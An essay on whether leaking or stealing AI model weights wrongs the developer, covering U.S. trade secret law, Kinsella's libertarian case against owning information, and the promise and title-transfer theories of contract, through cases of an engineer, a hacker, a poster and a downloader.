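# Trade secrecy and the moral status of leaked or stolen model weights

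## Model weights, trade secrets and what it means to wrong a developer

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware and software. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Most of the companies that build the most capable models keep the weights on their own servers, sell access to the models over the internet and treat the weights as a trade secret. Employees can leak the file and outsiders can steal it. Once it is on the public internet, people who had no part in the leak or theft can download and use it.

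The law forbids some of this conduct. Whether the conduct also wrongs the developer, by violating a duty owed to the developer, depends on an old dispute about whether anyone can own information. Some libertarians hold that nobody can, so only people who promised to keep a secret have a duty to keep it. Their critics think strangers can also have a duty to respect a secret.

### What a copy of the weights contains

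*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American policy institute RAND, describes weights as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Each parameter is a number. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that change how a model processes information. Training a language model sets these knobs. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of words, and usually further training on particular tasks, the developer saves the numbers to disk.

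To run the model, a computer loads the file into memory, turns the user's text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the parameters. The calculation doesn't change the parameters or use them up, and it needs nothing more from the company that trained the model. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the full weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The page accompanying the release, *Kimi K3*, offers them for research and deployment by others. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) reported that anyone can now run the system on their own infrastructure. Moonshot chose to publish its weights, but a stolen copy would produce the same results. A thief would still need software that arranges the numbers into the right layers, and enough specialised chips to hold them all in memory.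 These are real obstacles for a hobbyist, but small ones for a company or a government, which can rent the chips.

The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Two bytes is common but not universal. Our World in Data gives a figure of 700 gigabytes for the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which works out to four bytes each. Engineers can also shrink a finished model by rounding its numbers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at 56.9 gibibytes (about 61 gigabytes) in its two-byte version and 29.0 gibibytes in its one-byte version. The same rounding would reduce the two-terabyte file to about one terabyte. Even at full size, the file fits on a portable drive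 and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than moving the file. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive single training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover hardware and energy, carry wide uncertainty, and leave out most of what a developer spends on the way to a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on the final runs behind the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models that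 were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of the equivalent budget.

Salaries add to this cost. An earlier Epoch AI study of frontier models put research staff at 29–49% of development cost. Total spending has since grown very quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers the whole company rather than any one model.

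Someone who copies the weights gets the result of all this spending without the know-how behind it. They can run the model and train it further, but they do not learn which experiments failed or how to build the next model.

A developer whose weights are copied still has them and can keep serving its customers, which it could not do if a thief took its only server. It may not notice the copying for months. But it has lost its position as the only party able to run the model, and with it some of the price it can charge and its control over what others do with the system. Much of the argument over leaked weights concerns whether a developer can have a right to that exclusive position, or whether the position is only an advantage it enjoys while it lasts.

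### The three elements of a trade secret

American federal law offers a convenient definition, since several of the leading developers are American companies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets cover scientific, technical and business information of every kind, however the holder stores it, provided that it meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, separates them into three elements:

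1. The information is actually secret: other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

The first element depends on what is known to people who could make money from the information. Until 2016, when Congress changed the wording, the statute referred to "the public" instead. For weights, it therefore matters much more whether rival developers and would-be users have the file than whether the general public does. The second element requires reasonable measures, which need not be perfect. According to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a legal commentary, courts give great deference to passwords, other cybersecurity measures and restrictive terms of use. The Ninth Circuit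 notes that prosecutors need not prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. The third element is the easiest for a frontier model to meet, given what customers pay for access.

*Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* says that model weights can "potentially" be a trade secret and points to companies' practice. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of its open models but withheld those of its other ChatGPT models. Training a model largely on public text should not disqualify its weights. The Ninth Circuit allows that even a compilation made entirely of public information can qualify if someone has combined it in a novel way, and weights are further from their raw material than a compilation is. An employee's own skills and talents are never the employer's secret, so an engineer who leaves may take what she has learned about training models in general, but not the weights file.

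Trade secrecy differs from patents and copyright in what it requires of the holder and whom it restrains. To get a patent, an inventor must disclose the invention, which the patent office may publish in as little as 18 months. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for a limited term, even those who invented it independently. A trade secret requires no disclosure and lasts as long as the secrecy does, but it doesn't restrain independent inventors. Copyright protects original expression against copying, and there are doubts about whether it covers model weights, since a training program sets them and no human author chooses them. Trade secrecy requires neither originality nor a human inventor.

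In exchange, the holder of a trade secret gets a weaker right. Violating it is called misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret in a forbidden way. The U.S. Code lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Reverse engineering is working out how a product was made by examining it. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook, reports that every state's trade secret law permits it. If a rival buys a drink and works out the recipe by analysing it, the maker has no claim under trade secret law.

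Weights do not fit these two exceptions well. Training begins from random numbers and depends on the data, their order and countless engineering choices, so a second developer working alone could produce an equally capable model but would never arrive at the same trillion numbers. Examining the model's answers does not normally reveal the weights either. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, but this produces a different file. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose. Nor could a former employee memorise a trillion numbers, as they might a recipe. Anyone who holds a closed model's exact weights therefore has a copy of the developer's file, whether direct or made from another copy. Courts often have to ask whether a defendant might have discovered an ordinary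 secret honestly, but the origin of weights is seldom in doubt. The dispute is then over whether that origin places any duty on the person who now has them.

### Rights against everyone and rights against a party

In law, a right *in rem* binds everyone, whether or not they agreed to it. A developer's ownership of its servers is such a right, so even a stranger who has never heard of the company must not tamper with them. A right *in personam* binds only particular people, such as those who signed a contract. If an engineer promises a developer to keep its weights confidential, the promise by itself gives the developer a claim against her and no one else.

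The difference between rights against everyone and rights against particular parties is decisive after a leak, because a leak moves information from people who made promises to people who made none. If the developer has only property rights in its physical equipment and premises and contractual rights against particular parties, it has claims against intruders and signatories but needs a further argument for claims against anyone else. If it also has a right against everyone in the information itself, its claims extend to anyone who obtains a copy of the file.

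The legal right in a trade secret is wider than a contract right and narrower than ownership of a thing. The U.S. Code uses the property terms "owner" and "title", and it makes people liable who never agreed to anything. These include spies and anyone who uses a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through a thief or someone who broke a duty of secrecy. But anyone who discovers the secret independently is free to use it, while the law of land or chattels has no such exception for someone who finds his own way into another person's house. A legislature can create a right of whatever shape it likes, so the statute does not settle what strangers owed the developer before it was passed.

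### Wronging, harming and breaking the law

To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to them. People also use "wrong" more loosely, for acts that are harmful, illegal or bad in some other way, so a claim about leaked weights can be true in one sense and false in another.

Harm is the concept most easily confused with wronging. A rival that does its own research, trains a better model and releases it for free may take half of a developer's customers. This is a severe harm, but the rival has wronged nobody, because no company has a claim that others not compete with it. A developer can also be wronged without being harmed. If an engineer breaks a promise to her employer by copying the weights to a drive, then changes her mind and destroys the drive, the employer loses nothing, but she has still wronged it by breaking her promise. The size of a developer's loss, even a loss in the billions,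 is therefore not by itself evidence that the person who caused it violated a duty.

Being legally liable to a developer is also different from having wronged it. A court may hold a person liable for using weights that he knew were stolen, but one could still argue that he owed the developer nothing and that the statute grants a privilege rather than protecting an existing right. Someone else may wrong the developer in a way that no court would remedy, perhaps because the developer cannot prove it. There may also be a general duty to obey the law, but people owe that duty to their fellow citizens as a whole, so a breach gives the developer no special complaint.

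Publishing model weights may also breach duties owed to people other than the developer. RAND's report treats the misuse of frontier models as a danger alongside their theft. If someone publishes a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the patients may have a grievance against the publisher. That grievance would not depend on any right of the developer's, because the patients would have the same one if the developer had published the weights itself.

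An act can also wrong the developer and still be justified overall. An engineer who breaks a promise to expose a grave danger may have done the right thing and still owe her employer an explanation, or even compensation. So if someone wronged the developer, the developer has a complaint, but other considerations may outweigh it.

### One file and five parties

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A developer has spent several hundred million dollars training a model with one trillion parameters. It keeps the two-terabyte weights file on its own servers, lets only a few staff access it, and sells use of the model over the internet. The file leaves the company by one of two routes and then spreads further.

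Everyone accepts that a developer has some rights in the servers it owns and the agreements it has signed with its staff. Does it also have a right in the weights themselves, or do all its fair claims on others rest on its servers and contracts?

The *engineer* works for the developer and signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. She copies the weights to a drive and takes them home. She had permission to enter the building and open the file, so any wrong she did must come from what she promised. Did the agreement give the developer a claim to her silence, a claim to money if she breaks that silence, or ownership of something she has now taken?

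The *hacker* has signed nothing and has never dealt with the developer. He breaks into its servers from abroad and copies the same file. Does he wrong the developer only by using its machines without permission, or also by keeping the weights and running them on his own computer?

The *poster* receives the file from the engineer or the hacker and puts it on a public website. He made no promise and did not break into any system. But neither the engineer nor the hacker had the right to give him the weights. Does he therefore also lack the right to share them, and does it matter whether he knew where they came from?

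The *stranger* downloads the file from the website, where anyone can get it, and runs the model on hardware that she owns or rents. She may have read about the theft in the news, or she may think the model is an ordinary open release. She may also train it further, making a derivative model whose weights differ from the developer's. Does she owe the developer anything, and if so, where does that duty come from?

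## The claim that secrets bind only those who promised

Some libertarians think that the poster and the stranger owe the developer nothing, whatever the engineer or the hacker did. Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over their own bodies and possessions, and that force is justified only to protect those rights. Stephan Kinsella (2001), in *Against Intellectual Property*, argued that nobody can have rights of this kind in ideas. Kinsella is a patent attorney in Houston who wants to abolish patents. Most of his monograph concerns patents and copyright, but the argument applies to secrets too:

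1. People need property rights because some things allow only one user at a time, and without owners people would fight over them.
2. Information is different, because any number of people can use the same information at once.
3. So nobody can own information.
4. A contract binds only the people who made it.
5. So a stranger who learns a secret, and who neither promised silence nor broke in to get it, may use it as she likes.

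According to the contract-only account of secrets, a duty to keep a secret or not to use it comes only from agreement, apart from ordinary rights in bodies and physical things.

Kinsella illustrates the claim about property with a lawnmower. If its owner could instantly create another, a neighbour who took it would deprive him of nothing, and nobody would need a rule against taking lawnmowers. A technique for harvesting cotton is already like this, since its inventor can keep using it however many farmers copy him. Model weights fit the description well, since a leak leaves the developer with a working copy.

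Kinsella uses a story about oil to argue that strangers should be left free. Farmer Jed discovers oil under his land and plans to buy the neighbouring plots cheaply before anyone else knows. His neighbour Cooter sneaks onto the land, finds out about the oil and tells everyone at the barbershop. Kinsella grants that Cooter is liable for the trespass and the harm it caused. But the other neighbours, who now want far more for their land, neither trespassed nor promised Jed anything, so he thinks nobody may force them to sell as if they had never heard the news. When model weights are stolen, the hacker is in Cooter's position and a stranger who downloads the file is in the position of the other neighbours.

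The comparison is imperfect. Jed's neighbours cannot unlearn what they heard, and much of the story's appeal comes from how odd it would be to order them to pretend they hadn't heard it. Nobody has a trillion weights memorised, so the stranger could delete the file without pretending anything, and the developer asks less of her than Jed would have to ask of his neighbours. Still, none of the five steps depends on memory, and Kinsella has since applied them to files too.

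### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

The argument as listed has a gap. Even if nobody can own information and contracts bind only their parties, strangers might have some other duty to respect a secret. Kinsella's working paper *The Problem with Intellectual Property* (2025) closes the gap by holding that all rights are property rights. On this view, each person owns her body and the things she was first to use, received from an earlier owner or obtained as compensation for a wrong. Violating her rights always means physically using her body or her things without her consent.

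A version of the paper, Kinsella (2026), *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, appeared in August 2026 as a chapter in a handbook of business ethics. Both versions add "conflictable" to the older term "scarce". A thing is conflictable if one person's use of it shuts out another's. The new term avoids a misunderstanding, because good ideas are scarce in the everyday sense of being few.

The chapter also has an example that is closer to leaked weights than Jed's oil. An author sells books through Amazon, and every buyer agrees not to copy them. One buyer breaks the agreement and uploads the text. In Kinsella's view, anyone else may now download the file, print it and sell copies, because they have no contract with the author and need nobody's permission to use information. If he is right about books, the same reasoning seems to apply to leaked weights.

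### How Kinsella's view of trade secrets changed

In 2001 Kinsella wrote that trade secrets are easier to justify than patents or copyright, and he cited the view of Tom Palmer, another libertarian critic of intellectual property, that they emerge from ordinary common-law rights. He considered an employee who has agreed to keep a soft drink formula secret and leaves for a competitor. In his view, a court may properly stop the employee from revealing the formula and award damages against him, because he is breaking his contract. Kinsella called an order against the competitor "more questionable", since the competitor signed nothing, and allowed it only where the competitor acts as the employee's accomplice. A friendly critic on Mises Wire thought this exception might reach many more people than Kinsella intended.

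Twelve years later, Kinsella (2013) was blunter. In *My reddit “ask me anything”*, he invited questions from the public and called for the abolition of patents and copyright. When someone asked about other intellectual property, he said he also opposed trademark and trade secret law, and wrote that trade secret "should just be a private contract". The libertarian writer Charles Johnson (2013) preserved the exchange in *On Being Pretty Much O.K. With That*.

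Kinsella's answer on Reddit is a single line without a worked-out theory, and it may change little in the soft drink case. The exception for accomplices depends on the employee's breach of contract, not on any right in the formula, so it could survive the abolition of trade secret law. Kinsella gave up the idea that trade secret law should exist as a separate body of law. His earlier argument already pointed that way. If trade secret law is legitimate only where it enforces agreements and punishes trespass, then contract and trespass law are enough, and nothing justifies what trade secret law adds, such as liability for strangers who knowingly use a stolen secret.

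The 2025 and 2026 texts take the blunter position. They count trade secrets as intellectual property and call for abolishing all of it, although nearly all their arguments concern patents and copyright. One can doubt that trade secret law has a foundation of its own without being a libertarian. According to the blog Written Description (2018), the legal scholar Robert Bone thinks it has no justification except as a "parasite" on other legal norms.

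### Unsigned employees and corporate spies

A Reddit user named probablyreasonable asked whether Kinsella was joking. The user pointed out that departing employees often have not signed a confidentiality agreement, and that the person who discloses a secret may have no contract with its owner. Johnson replied that, as he understood Kinsella, people who signed nothing have violated no right they were bound to respect, so nobody may prosecute them. He added that companies might then have more trouble policing their secrets, and fewer might build a business on them, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be bad.

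The critic replied that unpunished corporate espionage would breed more of it, and that Kinsella's arguments presupposed a society of healthy, cooperative people. Johnson thought this was backwards, because espionage is a predictable reaction to business models that depend too heavily on secrecy. He argued that a company can make agreements and control who enters sensitive places or sees its documents. If these measures are not enough, it will lose its secrets, and if it cannot do without them, it will fail. Others will then start businesses that need less secrecy. He thought anyone who finds this unjust, or even undesirable, needs to give an argument. Johnson describes himself as a free-market anti-capitalist and openly hopes that open markets would break up large concentrations of corporate power.

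The critic overstated the problem. A spy who breaks into an office or a computer is still a trespasser, and no contract-only theorist wants to excuse him. The theory does leave unpunished insiders who never signed and outsiders who receive a secret without breaking in. A frontier developer can deal with the insiders by requiring a signature from everyone who has access to the weights. It cannot do the same with outsiders who post or receive leaked weights, because it will never meet them.

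Johnson's argument about justice has some force, since a company's losses do not by themselves show that anyone wronged it. His prediction that fewer companies will keep secrets is weaker. *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, which defends trade secret law for its effects, argues that without it firms in some industries would invest too much in secrecy. On this view, the law encourages disclosure because a firm that can sue is more willing to let others see what it has. A developer with no claim against strangers might publish its weights and earn its money in other ways, but it might just as well shut out outside researchers, keep its model off its partners' servers and tell its own staff less.

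### Other arguments for owning information

Even if property rights prevent fights over things that only one person can use, they may have other purposes. Kinsella quotes at length the philosopher David Kelley, a follower of Ayn Rand, who held that someone who creates a new product has a right to it "regardless of scarcity". Kelley thought that scarcity matters when people appropriate land and other natural resources, but that the basis of property is the creation of value. Many economists and lawyers instead defend patents and copyright as incentives to invent and write. If either defence succeeds, there is still an argument for owning model weights, even though the argument from scarcity fails because many people can run the same weights at once.

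Kinsella rejects both defences. Against the incentives defence, his 2026 chapter cites the economist Fritz Machlup, who studied the patent system for the US Senate in the 1950s and concluded that no economist could say with certainty whether it brought a net gain or a net loss. That finding concerns patents and may not apply to secrets. Against the creation defence, Kinsella argues that creating a thing is not enough to own it. A smith owns the sword she forges because she already owned the metal, and if the metal were someone else's, her work would not make the sword hers. Kelley could answer that a developer who trains a model on its own chips has used nobody else's materials, but authors whose books were in the training data might then use Kelley's argument against the developer.

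A better reply is that if the developer has a right that the stranger not run the weights, it has a veto over what she does with her own computer. Kinsella compares this to a restrictive covenant, which lets a landowner's neighbours forbid him to use his land in certain ways. A covenant is legitimate if the landowner agreed to it, but patents and copyright, he argues, impose the same kind of burden on owners who never agreed. In a footnote, he writes that the trouble with intellectual property is that it allocates rights in scarce things to people with no proper claim to them, not that ideas are "not property".

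This argument depends on the principle that an owner may do anything with her things that does not physically interfere with someone else's body or property. It is stronger than the list of five steps because it doesn't depend on information being easy to share. Defenders of trade secrets will reject the principle as too simple, but they then have to explain why training a model should give a company a say over computers it never bought.

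### Whether copying uses up exclusivity

A leak does end the developer's position as the only party able to run the model, and two parties cannot both hold that position. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson made a related point in *Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Rights* (2022), a talk he gave in 2013 in reply to Kinsella. He accepts that property requires scarcity, but argues that somebody has to think up knowledge, and that at the moment of discovery only the discoverer has it. Narveson says this is "scarcity enough for him to charge for the discovery".

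The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Kinsella quotes in his footnotes, comes close to agreeing. Mises regarded a recipe as normally a free good, because using it never exhausts it. But he added that a recipe can become an economic good if someone keeps it secret and others fail to guess it. The holder can then charge a monopoly price for as long as the secret lasts.

Kinsella can grant all this. Following the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, he holds that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. If a developer could own its exclusive position, an honest rival that trained an equally good model would be a thief. Narveson does not accept that conclusion, arguing that the first discoverer may not exclude someone who later makes the same discovery independently. His point about scarcity shows that a discoverer has something to sell, but it does not show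 that others must not get it elsewhere.

The developer could claim exclusivity only against people who hold copies of its own file, which are easy to tell from a rival's independent work. But the loss of exclusivity cannot justify this narrower claim, because an honest rival can end exclusivity too. The developer would have to explain what is wrong with copying itself, or with using a copy that became available through someone else's wrongdoing.

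### How far contracts can reach

Almost everyone accepts that a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Murray Rothbard, an economist and a founder of modern libertarianism, argued that sellers could restrict other people too by keeping the right to copy, so that no later holder acquires it. Others hope that a long enough chain of contracts could cover everyone who matters.

Kinsella thinks such chains would fail in practice. Suppose every buyer of a $20 book must promise not to copy it. If the penalty is one dollar, many buyers will copy the book and pay it. If the penalty is millions of dollars, most people will refuse the risk and look for a pirated copy instead. A developer that sells access over the internet is better placed than a publisher because its customers never receive the weights. It needs promises only from the staff and partners who can reach the file, and it can refuse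 access to anyone who won't promise. But a single breach can still give the file to someone who promised nothing.

Outsiders may not be free to ignore other people's agreements altogether. Kinsella holds an accomplice to a breach liable, even though the accomplice has signed nothing either. Kinsella can reply that the accomplice takes part in the breach, while someone who finds the file online a year later does not. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that people can have duties connected with a contract they are not party to.

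### Medical records and passwords

Private information is the hardest test for the view that all rights are property rights. Suppose a hospital clerk copies a patient's psychiatric records and sends them to a man who has never dealt with the hospital, and he posts them online. He signed nothing, broke into nothing and used only his own computer, and the hospital still has its copy. The reasoning that leaves the stranger free to run leaked weights implies that this man has not wronged the patient. It also implies that publishing someone's bank password does not wrong them, since a password is only a string of characters that any number of people can know at once. Most people would conclude that the argument is flawed.

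Passwords are an easier case for the contract-only view. A password does its damage when someone uses it to enter a bank account, because that person uses the bank's computers without permission and may also steal money. Someone who publishes a password for thieves to use looks like their accomplice. The contract-only view can therefore condemn the break-in, and often the publication too, without treating the password as anyone's property. The same reasoning applies to a password for the server where a developer keeps its weights.

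With medical records, the disclosure itself is the injury. The hospital promised the patient confidentiality and the clerk promised the hospital, so on this view there are claims against both, but not against the man who posted the records. Kinsella seems ready to accept this kind of result. In a footnote he lists rights in gathered information and in a person's name and likeness alongside patents and copyright. He thinks rights to reputation belong on the list too, and that defamation law is illegitimate. He could still call the man cruel and urge everyone to shun him, but he could not say the patient has a right against the man that a court should enforce.

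A less strict libertarian could give the patient a right of privacy that is not a kind of ownership. Her records describe her, and publishing them exposes her. A file of weights describes no one in that way, and a company has no intimate life to expose. This right would therefore protect the patient and still leave the stranger free to run the model. This reply is more plausible, but it gives up the claim that every right is a property right. If strangers can have a duty that comes from neither property nor promises, a developer may reasonably ask whether some such duty protects its secrets as well. The patient's case does not prove that one does, but it means the contract-only theorist has to argue that no other duties exist rather than assume it.

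### What the developer can still claim

Even if the contract-only account is right, the developer keeps its rights in its hardware. The hacker needs permission to use the developer's servers, as Cooter needed permission to walk on Jed's land. The developer may also make the file as hard to reach as it likes. Kinsella regards the cost of keeping people out as an ordinary business expense, and quotes Palmer on cinemas, which pay for walls, ticket windows and ushers.

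Rules against fraud survive too, although they mostly protect people other than the developer. Kinsella imagines the owner of a failing hamburger chain who renames it after a more successful one. In his view, the customers who were fooled may sue, but the successful chain may not. Likewise, if the poster sold access to the leaked model as the developer's official service, he would defraud the customers who believed him, but he would defraud nobody if he told them it was a leaked copy.

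Customers could also refuse to deal with a company that runs leaked weights, even if the developer had no right to stop that company from running them. Cato Unbound's *Owning Ideas Means Owning People* (2008), an essay on how inventors and artists might manage without patents and copyright, suggests organised boycotts and charitable patronage alongside contracts.

The developer's remaining claim against the engineer rests on her promise, and it may be smaller than she or her employer supposed when she signed. In his 2026 chapter, Kinsella rejects the idea that promises bind at all. He thinks a contract can only transfer ownership of things, such as a sum of money that falls due if she leaks the file. On that theory, the developer might have a right to the payment but no right to stop her from leaking.

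## Employees and licensees who leak weights they promised to protect

Even libertarians who reject all intellectual property accept that an engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement and then takes the weights file home has made a binding agreement of some kind. But they disagree about what she owes the developer if she breaks it. Depending on what makes a contract binding, she could owe her silence, a sum of money or, if the agreement mentions no money, nothing that a court may enforce.

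### Promises and transfers of title

One common view is that contracts bind because promises do, which the legal scholar Charles Fried defended in *Contract as Promise* (1981). On this view, an engineer who promises to keep a developer's weights secret invites the developer to rely on her word. Once the developer gives her access because of that promise, she owes it secrecy. If she leaks the weights, she wrongs the developer even if the developer loses nothing, and a court that restrains her or awards damages is holding her to an obligation she chose.

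Williamson Evers, in a 1977 article on contract law, and Murray Rothbard, in the chapter on contracts in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), rejected this answer. Under their title-transfer theory, a contract is enforceable only as a transfer of ownership, possibly conditional, and not as a bare promise. A borrower who takes $1,000 today and agrees to repay $1,100 in a year has transferred title to the $1,100 as of that date. If he keeps the money after that, he is keeping the lender's property.

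Rothbard contrasts this with an actor who agrees to appear at a theatre and then stays away. Nobody may force him to perform, and he does not owe the theatre the cost of its advertising, because he transferred nothing to it. If the theatre paid him in advance, he must return the fee, and if he agreed to forfeit a sum for failing to appear, he owes that sum. Rothbard reasons that people can transfer money and land but not control over their own will, so they remain free to change their minds. He accepts that keeping a promise may be the moral thing to do, but he thinks the law should use force only to protect property.

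A confidentiality agreement with no money term looks like the actor's agreement. The engineer has promised not to do certain things with her own hands and her own computer, and nothing changes owner if she does them anyway. A title-transfer theorist can still say that she wronged the developer by breaking her word, but not that she violated a right that a court should enforce.

Rothbard himself did not reach this conclusion about secrets. In a passage reproduced on C4SIF, Kinsella's website of arguments against intellectual property, Rothbard imagines an inventor, Brown, who shows Green a secret invention on condition that Green keep it private. Rothbard held that Green owns the knowledge only conditionally and is "to that extent a thief" if he discloses it. A developer could say the same of an engineer who leaks its weights. Kinsella objects that the argument assumes people can own knowledge,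 which is what it needs to prove. If they cannot, Brown kept no title that Green could violate, and their agreement is again a bare promise.

Rothbard's theory of contract therefore protects the developer only if one also accepts his view that knowledge can be owned. Kinsella accepts the theory of contract but rejects the ownership of knowledge, so his contract-only account gives the developer surprisingly little protection even against a leaker who signed a contract.

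The theory also makes the developer's claim depend heavily on what the engineer intended when she signed. If she already planned to leak the file, she obtained access by fraud, and the developer never really consented to it. If she meant to keep her word and changed her mind a year later, there was no fraud. The developer relied on her in the same way and lost the same file in both cases, so it is hard to believe that it has a serious grievance in the first case and no enforceable claim in the second. A defender of the theory would reply that courts should not enforce a promise just because someone relied on it, and that a developer that wants security should ask for more than a promise.

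### A $5 million penalty

Suppose the developer asks for a stronger guarantee, and the agreement provides that $5 million of the engineer's money becomes the developer's if she discloses the weights. She owns $1 million in all, and the weights cost $1 billion to produce.

When she leaks the file, the developer has a right to the $5 million penalty but collects only $1 million. It can pursue her future earnings for the other $4 million only if a person can transfer title to money she does not yet have, which is a difficult point for a theory that treats debts as property. Even full payment would cover only 0.5% of the $1 billion the weights cost to produce. The developer does not lose that whole amount, since it still has its own copy, but if the leak destroyed only a tenth of the investment's value, the loss would be $100 million, twenty times the penalty.

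The penalty is also a poor deterrent. If a buyer offers the engineer $10 million for the file, she can pay the developer in full and keep $5 million. If she leaks on principle, she may see the penalty as the price of doing so. Raising the penalty to $1 billion would hardly change her calculation, because she has only $1 million to lose either way.

Kinsella's remark that book buyers will agree to small penalties but not huge ones applies to engineers with some changes. A reader who dislikes the terms can find a pirated copy, whereas an engineer gets a salary and shares for signing, so she might accept some risk for higher pay. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will one day blame her for someone else's leak. If she has $1 million to lose, her expected loss is $10,000, which a modest raise would cover. A modest raise would not make up for the risk of a $1 billion claim that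 followed her for life, and she could take a job with a rival that did not ask for it. Developers can probably get engineers to agree to larger penalties than a bookseller could get from readers, but not to penalties close to what the developers themselves could lose from a leak.

For cases like the actor's, Rothbard suggested performance bonds, in which the person making the promise pledges a sum in advance against a failure to perform. An insurer could provide the engineer's bond. If it put the chance of a leak at one in a thousand each year, then to break even it would have to charge, for each person with access to the file, $5,000 a year on a $5 million bond or $1 million a year on a $1 billion bond. The developer would get its money, but an engineer whose insurer pays has less reason to keep the secret.

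Shares that the engineer forfeits if she leaks may work better, because the developer can hold them until she leaves and does not have to collect anything from her. Pay at the leading companies is high enough to make this realistic. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li alleges that the company arranged for him to sell about $7 million of its stock in the weeks before he left. A forfeiture clause could have put all of that at stake while he still held the shares.

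Under the promise theory, a court could award damages for the developer's whole loss, but if the engineer can pay only $1 million, the developer will recover only that much. The theory also provides a reason to stop her before she leaks the weights.

### Whether a court may order silence

An injunction is a court order to do something or refrain from it, and a person who disobeys may be fined or jailed. Kinsella approved of an injunction against the employee with the soft drink formula because the employee was breaking his contract. That reasoning fits the promise theory but fits the title-transfer theory badly. The employee has not transferred his body or belongings to anyone, yet the injunction restricts what he does with them, as do the patents Kinsella opposes.

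Employers use the agreement to try to settle the remedy for a leak. xAI's employees agree that any violation would cause the company "immediate and irreparable injury" and that it may seek an injunction without posting a bond, which would cover the employee's losses if the order proved unjustified. A promise theorist can accept this clause as written. Rothbard would treat advance consent to an injunction as another promise about one's future will, which one may take back.

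A developer that accepted the title-transfer theory could still do better by relying on its ownership of the computers. It can let the engineer use them only for her work. If she copies the file for herself, she exceeds that permission and becomes a trespasser, responsible like Cooter for the harm that follows, including any leak. American computer crime law is narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal statute does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access. But that decision interpreted a statute and does not limit the conditions an owner may attach to the use of its machines.

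The contract could also transfer ownership of a physical object. It might provide that if the engineer stores the weights on a drive she owns without permission, the drive becomes the developer's property. An honest engineer would lose nothing under this term, so she would have little reason to refuse it. If an engineer did copy the weights, uploading them from that drive would be an unauthorised use of the developer's property, and a court could order her to hand over the drive just as it could order the return of a stolen car.

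The title-transfer theory allows something close to an injunction if the developer drafts its contracts with the theory in mind. This protection ends once the file reaches a device the engineer never owned, such as a cloud company's server or the laptop of the person who posted it.

### Unsigned employees and licensees

Johnson thought that employees who signed nothing violate no right by disclosing a secret. Kinsella, however, does not deny that people can take on contractual obligations tacitly. A diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it without saying so, and an engineer who accepts a salary, a password and a warning that the weights are confidential has arguably agreed in the same way to keep them confidential. But under the title-transfer theory, a tacit agreement to stay silent is still only a promise, and nobody tacitly agrees to pay a $5 million penalty for breaking it. The developer's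 best claim against an unsigned engineer under that theory is that she exceeded her permission to use its computers, because that claim doesn't depend on her having signed anything.

American agency law also bars an employee from using or passing on her employer's confidential information for her own purposes, whether or not she has signed anything, because she receives it in order to act on the employer's behalf. xAI's agreement relies on this duty as well as on a promise of secrecy, since it has the employee acknowledge that the job itself "creates a relationship of confidence and trust".

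An employee's duty to keep secrets might come from the job itself, or only from a term that any sensible employee would take herself to have accepted. To test this, we can imagine an engineer who announces on her first day that she will not keep secrets. The developer hires her anyway and gives her the weights. If she later publishes them, the natural reaction is that the developer accepted that risk. This suggests that the duty comes mostly from agreement, and that a contract-only theorist who accepts tacit promises can explain most duties of confidence at work, while a title-transfer theorist cannot because he thinks tacit promises do not bind.

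Licensees are outside organisations that receive the weights under an agreement, such as cloud companies that host a model or researchers who study it. Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023 to approved researchers only, and the weights were on the public internet within about a week. A licensee may make much the same promise as an engineer, but a large cloud company can pay a $1 billion penalty and has the lawyers and insurers to put a price on the risk. A university laboratory is in much the same position as the engineer. In both organisations, the person who leaks the file has probably signed an agreement with the licensee, not the developer. The developer then has a claim against the licensee, which must pursue its own employee.

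### The cases of Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

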